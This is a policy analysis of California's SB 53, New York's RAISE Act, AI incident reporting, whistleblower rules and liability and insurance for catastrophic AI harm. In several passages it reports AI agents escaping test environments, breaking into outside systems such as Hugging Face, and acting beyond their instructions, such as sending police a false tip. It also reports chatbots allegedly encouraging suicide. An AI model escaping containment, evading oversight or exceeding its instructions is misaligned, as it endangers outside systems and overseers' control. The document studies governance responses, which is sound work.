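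Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These events included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. A developer could still have denied that the risk had increased, but OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why the escape did not count.

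In September, Senator Scott Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of frontier development, with independent verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). This would address the race between companies but leave the reporting rule unchanged, so a regulator would still depend on SB 53 for information about incidents.

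The state assembly may go further. At a hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). One useful change would be to require developers to report a list of events that staff can observe without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test environment, tampering with its logs or obtaining credentials that nobody gave it.

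### Too many reports, and fear of sending them

A list like that could produce many reports. If 1 in 1,000 of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had contained something reportable, that review alone would have produced 141 reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who check them, and that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

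A government can also have excellent data on near misses and fail to act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that in just over three years, helicopters and commercial planes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times, and much closer on 85 of those occasions. The FAA had the data on these events, which shared a mechanism with the collision, but had not closed the dangerous helicopter route.

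Grouping reports would help. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that EU rules on computer failures at financial companies combine incidents with the same root cause. A developer could send one report on a faulty test environment, with the number of escapes, instead of a form for each escape. The agency would then need staff who could recognise the most dangerous reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort reports as one of California's main decisions in putting SB 53 into practice, and expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

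Fear of liability creates the opposite problem, too few reports. Wei and Heim find that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because people who expect a fine won't voluntarily admit mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they disclose near misses. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the state, which could make other companies cautious about reporting.

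SB 53 offers confidentiality but no such protection. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without identifying details. Confidentiality may reassure developers, but a yearly summary is far too slow to warn anyone else about a fault in a test environment. United's warning before the Dulles crash failed because it stayed inside the company, whereas OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models.

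Aviation's promise of anonymity would be difficult to copy because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company had sent an unnamed report. Protection from penalties would be easier to adapt. A law could protect engineers who report mistakes and limit fines for companies that promptly disclose a near miss, while leaving the companies liable for any damage to outsiders. The FAA similarly excludes accidents and deliberate violations from the protection it offers pilots.

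## Do transparency duties change what frontier developers do?

Transparency duties have changed what frontier developers publish, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed which models developers release or how they test them. There has been little time to gather such evidence, since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

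### Who reads the information, and what can they do with it?

Disclosure reduces a danger only if someone outside the company reads the information, understands it, and can reward or punish the company for it. A company that expects this has a reason to fix problems before it has to disclose them.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a simple example of a transparency duty. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed a letter grade from their latest inspection. A customer can read the grade in a second and eat somewhere else. Even so, researchers disagree about whether the grades reduced food poisoning.

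AI notices to consumers work in a similar way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Utah law that requires many chatbots to identify themselves as synthetic, which helps users decide how far to trust an answer. The notice does much less about catastrophic risk, because a user can't tell from it whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and switching to another chatbot wouldn't protect the user from that attack.

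Model documentation has more specialised readers, such as software companies, researchers and copyright holders. A separate California law, described in a legislative digest on CalMatters, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. A novelist could use that information to find out whether a developer had copied their books, and then sue. But a description of the training data doesn't show what the finished model can do.

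Safety frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities directly, but few people can judge them. Most customers can't tell whether a test for biological weapons risks is any good. The people most likely to react to them are officials, journalists, rival developers and a few nonprofit groups.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a model meant to exceed the law's computing threshold, and computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

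Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside evaluators;
- protects unreleased model weights;
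- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Internal use doesn't count as a release, and neither does giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing. OpenAI therefore had no duty to publish a report on the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

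The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its turnover. However, SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the Attorney General could try to count every missing document separately.

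SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. A developer could promise only to test its models for weapons risks and publish a summary, then release a model that did badly on those tests without breaking this law. If it had also promised to withhold such a model, releasing it would be illegal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

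### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know whether a company has kept its promises. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

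An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, these developers must share the reports with their directors, except any director accused in them.

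The whistleblower protection doesn't cover talking to journalists. It also doesn't cover employees outside safety jobs, including many engineers who might notice a problem. They have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct but may not protect those who report dangerous conduct that is lawful.

When OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026, even a safety employee might have hesitated to report it, because it would have been hard to argue that the escape threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Reporting a broken promise would have been easier, but only if OpenAI had clearly promised in its framework to keep tests contained.

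### How New York's law differs

The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dropped that rule and copied most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining differences from SB 53 are mainly administrative.

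| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Agency that receives confidential reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years |
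| Power to add duties | Mostly left to the legislature | The office can make rules and consider further reporting or publication duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |

The New York office's power to make rules could matter most. If frameworks turn out to be vague, the office may be able to demand more information without waiting for a new law. But the Act gives it no express power to decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

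### What developers disclosed before the law

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which could lower the average even if the other companies disclosed as much as before. Adding companies doesn't explain why Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, though the new indicators might explain some of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

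The index appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it shows how developers behaved without such a law. It also doesn't measure safety, since a developer can gain points for describing its data without doing anything to prevent loss of control.

Companies' record of keeping voluntary safety promises was also uneven. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. The companies earned about half the available points on average, and 11 scored zero for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues relied on public evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that scored zero had poor security or had good security and said nothing about it.

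### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that the company's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage. It found no sign that OpenAI had applied them.

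OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not, according to its tests and experts. Nolan notes that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these risks, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests.

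The second allegation came in September, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had assigned no public risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July attack had made prominent.

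OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Both sides can find support in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that each model has tiers to review. But it also says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

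If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have violated its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its release reports, it may have violated SB 53's separate duty to publish summaries of its assessments and their results. The maximum penalty would be $3 million for three violations, or $12 million if the Attorney General counted all four missing categories for each of the three models.

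The state's public response has concentrated on the Hugging Face attack. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny any investigation into the first allegation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The California Department of Justice announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI as part of its investigation into the company's incidents, and said it was also monitoring whether the industry complied with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

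The California Attorney General sued in November, citing the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on the first page of the complaint. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute, so the case could still involve SB 53. No court has yet decided whether leaving out a risk tier violates SB 53.

The allegations do show that disclosure can help outsiders check a company. A small nonprofit with no inside access compared OpenAI's promises with its release reports, and reporters then asked the company to explain the difference. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by then. A transparency report is due only on the day of release, so outsiders get no time to object beforehand.

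### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of an approach that Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify". Newsom requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They argue that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise but have not agreed on what to disclose. They therefore recommend that the state set clear standards for what companies publish and that independent people check it.

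Those checks would come from outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harm. Bommasani and colleagues want legal protection for evaluators so that companies can't stop legitimate testing by threatening to sue. They also want lawmakers to accept evidence from simulations and other industries, as well as from harm that has already happened.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and colleagues, explains why a state might start with disclosure. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. Mandatory disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

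Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. In their view, the state also still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. Several people, including Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on both the 2025 and 2026 reports, so the second is not an independent assessment of the first.

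So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. No official has to approve a developer's framework, and the law gives the state no power to test models itself. The Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation, as OpenAI's case shows, but usually needs a reason to open one. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

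### Promising less

One objection is that legally binding promises give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards will almost never break the law, as it could if it promised to withhold any model above a precise threshold.

OpenAI's two documents show how this could happen. It designed the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, so OpenAI's own wording may determine whether it covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. This doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its promises because of SB 53, since companies also revise voluntary policies. In 2025, before the law existed, OpenAI gave itself room to relax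 its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

SB 53 requires developers to publish changes that weaken their frameworks but doesn't prevent those changes. The 30-day period for publishing also seems to start when the developer makes the change, so a developer might weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later.

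The rule against false statements covers anything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in documents outside the framework the law requires, so OpenAI can't avoid the rule by moving a claim into its Preparedness Framework. But the rule can't make a company promise more. A minimum standard could, and customers or investors might if they refused to deal with a company that had weakened its framework, though there is little sign of that yet.

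### Information that is dangerous to publish

Full disclosure could also help attackers, as it could with audits. Details of how a company filters dangerous questions, monitors its models or protects their weights could show them how to get past those safeguards.

SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified, but nobody has to approve it beforehand.

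The trade-secret exception is the easiest to apply too broadly. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI challenged California's training-data law, arguing that its datasets and how it uses them are trade secrets. A developer could make a similar argument about its safety tests, which may reveal how it trains its models.

Much of the information that would help outsiders isn't dangerous, though. A developer can say whether it ran a promised test, which risk tier the model reached, and whether an outside evaluator agreed, without explaining how to misuse the model. The tiers missing from OpenAI's reports are one example. OpenAI had already told the public that Astra could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, so publishing its loss-of-control tier, a number from one to three, would have given attackers very little.

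Officials must review the details that do have to stay secret on the public's behalf, and they need enough expertise to notice a weak assessment. New York will charge large developers to fund the office that does this work. California gave the job to its emergency services agency, which receives summaries of developers' assessments of internal use, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full versions.

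## Can liability deter harm too large for any company to pay for?

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. Ordinary damages can therefore deter a billion-dollar accident at a rich frontier developer, but the developer could not pay most of the cost of a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. Legal scholars have proposed ways to make developers pay for that larger risk in advance, but these proposals need court powers or risk estimates that do not yet exist.

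### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on better monitoring for a test, which would lower the chance of a $100 million accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The monitoring is worth buying because it prevents $2 million in expected harm. If the victims bear the loss, though, the developer saves money by going without it. Having to compensate them in full would give the developer a financial reason to buy the monitoring, even if no regulator knows such monitoring exists.

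American accident law usually requires the victim to show that the defendant was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. A developer that skipped the $1 million monitoring would probably lose, but if it had bought the monitoring, it would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened.

Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. The careful developer would still owe an average of $1 million per test (1 per cent of $100 million), so it would run only tests worth more than that. Strict liability therefore discourages needless risky activity as well as carelessness.

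Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The victim has to show that the design, manufacture or warnings were defective. Product liability suits a chatbot that millions of people use, but not a prototype that never left the laboratory.

Negligence would probably be enough to hold OpenAI liable for the attack on Hugging Face, because known control methods would have prevented it and staff had seen agents reaching the internet weeks earlier. Strict liability would matter more if a model escaped from a developer that had taken every known precaution. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* that advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can remove, and that courts should apply strict liability to it, as they do to blasting. Juries would then not have to use cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care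 required.

Porcaro concedes that courts developed this doctrine for physical injury and damage, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly took data. American negligence law has a similar limit, since it often denies strangers compensation for purely financial losses. If an AI-driven attack shut down payment systems for a week, many of the businesses that lost sales might recover nothing.

### A $10 trillion harm and a $500 billion company

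*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a party's assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. If a company worth *E* has a probability *p* of causing harm of size *H*, and *H* is larger than *E*, society's expected loss is *pH* but the company expects to pay only *pE*.

Take a company worth $500 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in harm.

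| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of halving the probability | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Value of reducing the harm to $1 trillion | $90 billion | Nothing |

If halving the probability costs $10 billion, society would gain $40 billion overall, but the company would lose $7.5 billion. The company has even less incentive to invest in measures that limit a disaster, such as a faster way to shut down escaped agents. As the last row shows, these are worth nothing to the company if the remaining harm would still bankrupt it.

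Negligence can deter more strongly than strict liability here. Under negligence, a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens, so it would spend up to $5 billion on that precaution. Under strict liability it would spend at most $2.5 billion, because it would still have to pay if the disaster happened. Negligence loses this advantage if the victims cannot prove which precaution the company should have taken.

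The incentive may be weaker than these figures suggest, because a company's shares would lose much of their value after a disaster, leaving less for victims to collect. Executives also have reasons other than money to avoid killing millions of people, but those exist with or without liability.

A large company could pay for some of the events that the law calls catastrophic. A company worth $500 billion could pay for a $100 billion accident, which is 100 times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so ordinary damages can still make it take the full cost into account.

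### Charging for the disaster in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Punitive damages are payments beyond compensation that punish a defendant and discourage similar conduct. If a developer caused a small harm through conduct that also risked an uninsurable disaster, the court would add an amount for that risk.

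In the example above, the company expects to pay $5 billion of a $100 billion expected loss, which leaves $95 billion unpaid. Suppose the same weakness in its safeguards also causes *n* smaller accidents on average. The extra award in each case would be

*p*(*H* − *E*)/*n*.

With 50 smaller accidents, that comes to $1.9 billion each. If the company now takes a precaution that halves both the number of accidents and the chance of disaster, it avoids 25 awards totaling $47.5 billion and saves the $2.5 billion in the table. The total of $50 billion equals the precaution's value to society.

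According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil combines these awards with strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's capabilities are. The insurance would increase the amount available to pay victims.

Researchers disagree about how much governments should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect it mostly to fill gaps until there is meaningful regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

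### Whether there are smaller cases

Weil's method depends on smaller accidents happening before the catastrophe. If the company in the example had only a 10 per cent chance of causing one, the award would have to be $950 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. The company could pay the awards only if the expected number of smaller accidents were at least about 0.2.

Loss of control probably passes this test, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into outside systems. Misuse of biology may not pass, because its first visible sign could be an outbreak.

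Even a failure that reveals a problem with an AI system may leave nobody with a loss to claim for. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that an Anthropic research agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and tried to complete visa applications. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the State Department never processed the forms. The agent acted outside its instructions in both cases, but neither seems to have caused damage that a court could compensate.

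A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a patch that stopped all 50 accidents would save the company $95 billion in punitive damages even if the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent. Weil acknowledges this and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

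This condition would exclude many present harms. For example, the cheapest way to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide might be to change how it responds to a distressed user, which would not reduce the risk from pathogens. The Hugging Face case could meet the condition, because better isolation of test environments would have protected the company and would also make a larger escape less likely.

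Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, doubts that the method would change much. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout argues that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that the awards would be an indirect and noisy signal to developers. The noise could be large because each award would depend on a jury's estimate of the risk. In the example, a jury that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would award $1.9 billion, while a jury that put it at 1 in 100,000 would award $1.9 million.

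### What American courts would allow

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, describes the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in existing law. Courts or legislatures would have to fill them.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. If a smaller AI accident cost its victim $10 million, Weil's award of $1.9 billion would be 190 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not part of the case, which would include almost everyone an AI catastrophe could hurt.

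Some precedent does support punitive damages far above the actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million in a case with $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm. But that scheme was a deliberate fraud, and a jury could estimate the potential loss, which was in the millions of dollars, much more easily than the cost of a hypothetical pandemic. Trout warns that the awards Weil proposes would require a major change in doctrine that would affect all of tort law.

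A legislature could avoid part of the problem by charging a fixed penalty each time an AI system escapes from a test environment. Courts would have less to estimate, and the government could collect even if nobody had suffered a loss. But such a penalty would be closer to ordinary regulation than to damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can give a small company a stronger incentive to prevent large harms. A start-up worth $1 billion that ran the same 1 per cent risk would gain only $5 million from halving it. If the law required $100 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion. If the insurer could see that the start-up had halved the risk, it could lower the price by $500 million.

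Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring companies to buy liability insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they can't, the requirement weakens incentives, because a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one and the insurer pays for the accident. The requirement may also exclude companies with few assets whose activities would benefit society. Even after halving the risk, the start-up in the example could afford its premium only if investors gave it more money.

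For the richest developers, compulsory insurance makes much less difference. Adding $100 billion of cover to a company worth $500 billion would raise the value of halving the risk from $2.5 billion to $3 billion, still far below $50 billion. Insurers could not cover the full $10 trillion. American property and casualty insurers had a little over $1 trillion of surplus at the end of 2024, and they need that money for everything else they insure. Trout writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that no commercial insurer could cover a risk of human extinction.

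### The nuclear precedent

Governments faced a similar problem when they wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay for an accident and makes companies share the cost. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large commercial reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion.

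Sharing the cost gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. The insurers also send engineers to inspect plants. It is hard to tell how much this has improved safety, because nuclear operators also need licences and face government inspectors.

Trout applies this precedent to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for specified critical events, up to a limit. Only they would be liable, so victims could not also sue the company that supplied the chips or the business that used the model. This would reduce litigation and keep several insurers from setting aside money for the same event.

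Trout points out that a company's solvency already limits what it can pay, so a legal limit on liability may weaken the incentive to be careful less than it seems to. Japanese law, for example, put no limit on the liability of TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but required financial cover of only ¥120 billion per site. Unlimited liability did not prevent the 2011 accident, and TEPCO needed state support to pay compensation, which has exceeded ¥10 trillion.

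The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about whether insurers could price the risk. Nuclear insurers can rely on old data because reactors change little from year to year, whereas frontier models change every few months. The cost would also be split among far fewer companies. Six developers could raise $16 billion by paying about $2.7 billion each, but the total would cover less than 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

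Trout therefore wants the government to insure the disasters that commercial insurers can't, and to charge developers premiums according to their risk. Unlike Weil's awards, these premiums would not depend on a smaller accident happening first. But the government would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster, so its premiums could be as unreliable as a jury's awards.

### What insurers now do about AI

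Insurers are moving away from AI risks before any law requires them to cover them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and professional policies that cover mistakes in a company's work. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies do not mention AI. A customer may therefore have to make a claim to find out whether it is covered.

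Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI risk, told a podcast that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in that argument, but other observers have reached similar conclusions. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to strengthen the market, mainly so that more businesses will use AI.

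Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, such as an accounting firm whose software makes a mistake, so they are weak evidence of how insurers judge the risk of a frontier model escaping. They still matter for developers, because a customer without insurance has more reason to demand that the developer cover its losses. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic discloses promises of this kind with no upper limit and warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

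An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect a developer's safeguards against it or to offer lower premiums for better ones. Compulsory insurance could give insurers that reason if they agreed to sell the policies. If they refused, either the requirement would in effect ban development or the government would have to provide the cover itself.

### What the wrongful-death suits changed

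The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are the best evidence of how AI companies respond to liability. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product in claims about its design. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no appeals court ruled on that point.

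Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with assets of $50 million to $100 million (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026) and debts of more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The company hopes to complete a court-supervised sale by the end of the year. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and it was unclear from the early filings what would happen to the remaining claims.

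Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). But its bankruptcy shows that a company can become judgment-proof over present harms too, even when losses are far below the trillions. Garcia had also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. A richer co-defendant can pay victims when the company cannot, if it shares legal responsibility.

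OpenAI has more money and faces a growing number of lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026)). The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family alleges that ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

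Both companies changed their products after families sued.

| Change | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources | None |
| Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters | None |
| OpenAI introduced parental controls and began estimating users' ages | Almost none, since dangerous users can be adults |
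| OpenAI began detecting signs of acute distress in teenagers' conversations and alerting parents after human review | Indirect, because similar monitoring and review could identify someone planning an attack |

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, which suggests that the suits had some effect. But politicians, regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to liability.

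None of these changes makes a model less capable of helping with a weapon or a test environment harder to escape. The suits could still affect catastrophic risk by revealing how companies test their models. Several families allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their relatives used. If a court ordered OpenAI to hand over its testing records, or a jury found that a rushed release was negligent, developers would have a reason to test every model for longer, including for dangerous capabilities.

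Lawsuits over escaped agents would address the danger more directly. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing one over attacks by its agents, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Anthropic has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

### The new rules in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software.

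The Directive makes complex cases easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The old rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, but the Directive does not. A manufacturer also remains fully liable even if someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. If a terrorist used a released model to help carry out an attack, victims could therefore argue that the model's weak safeguards were a defect.

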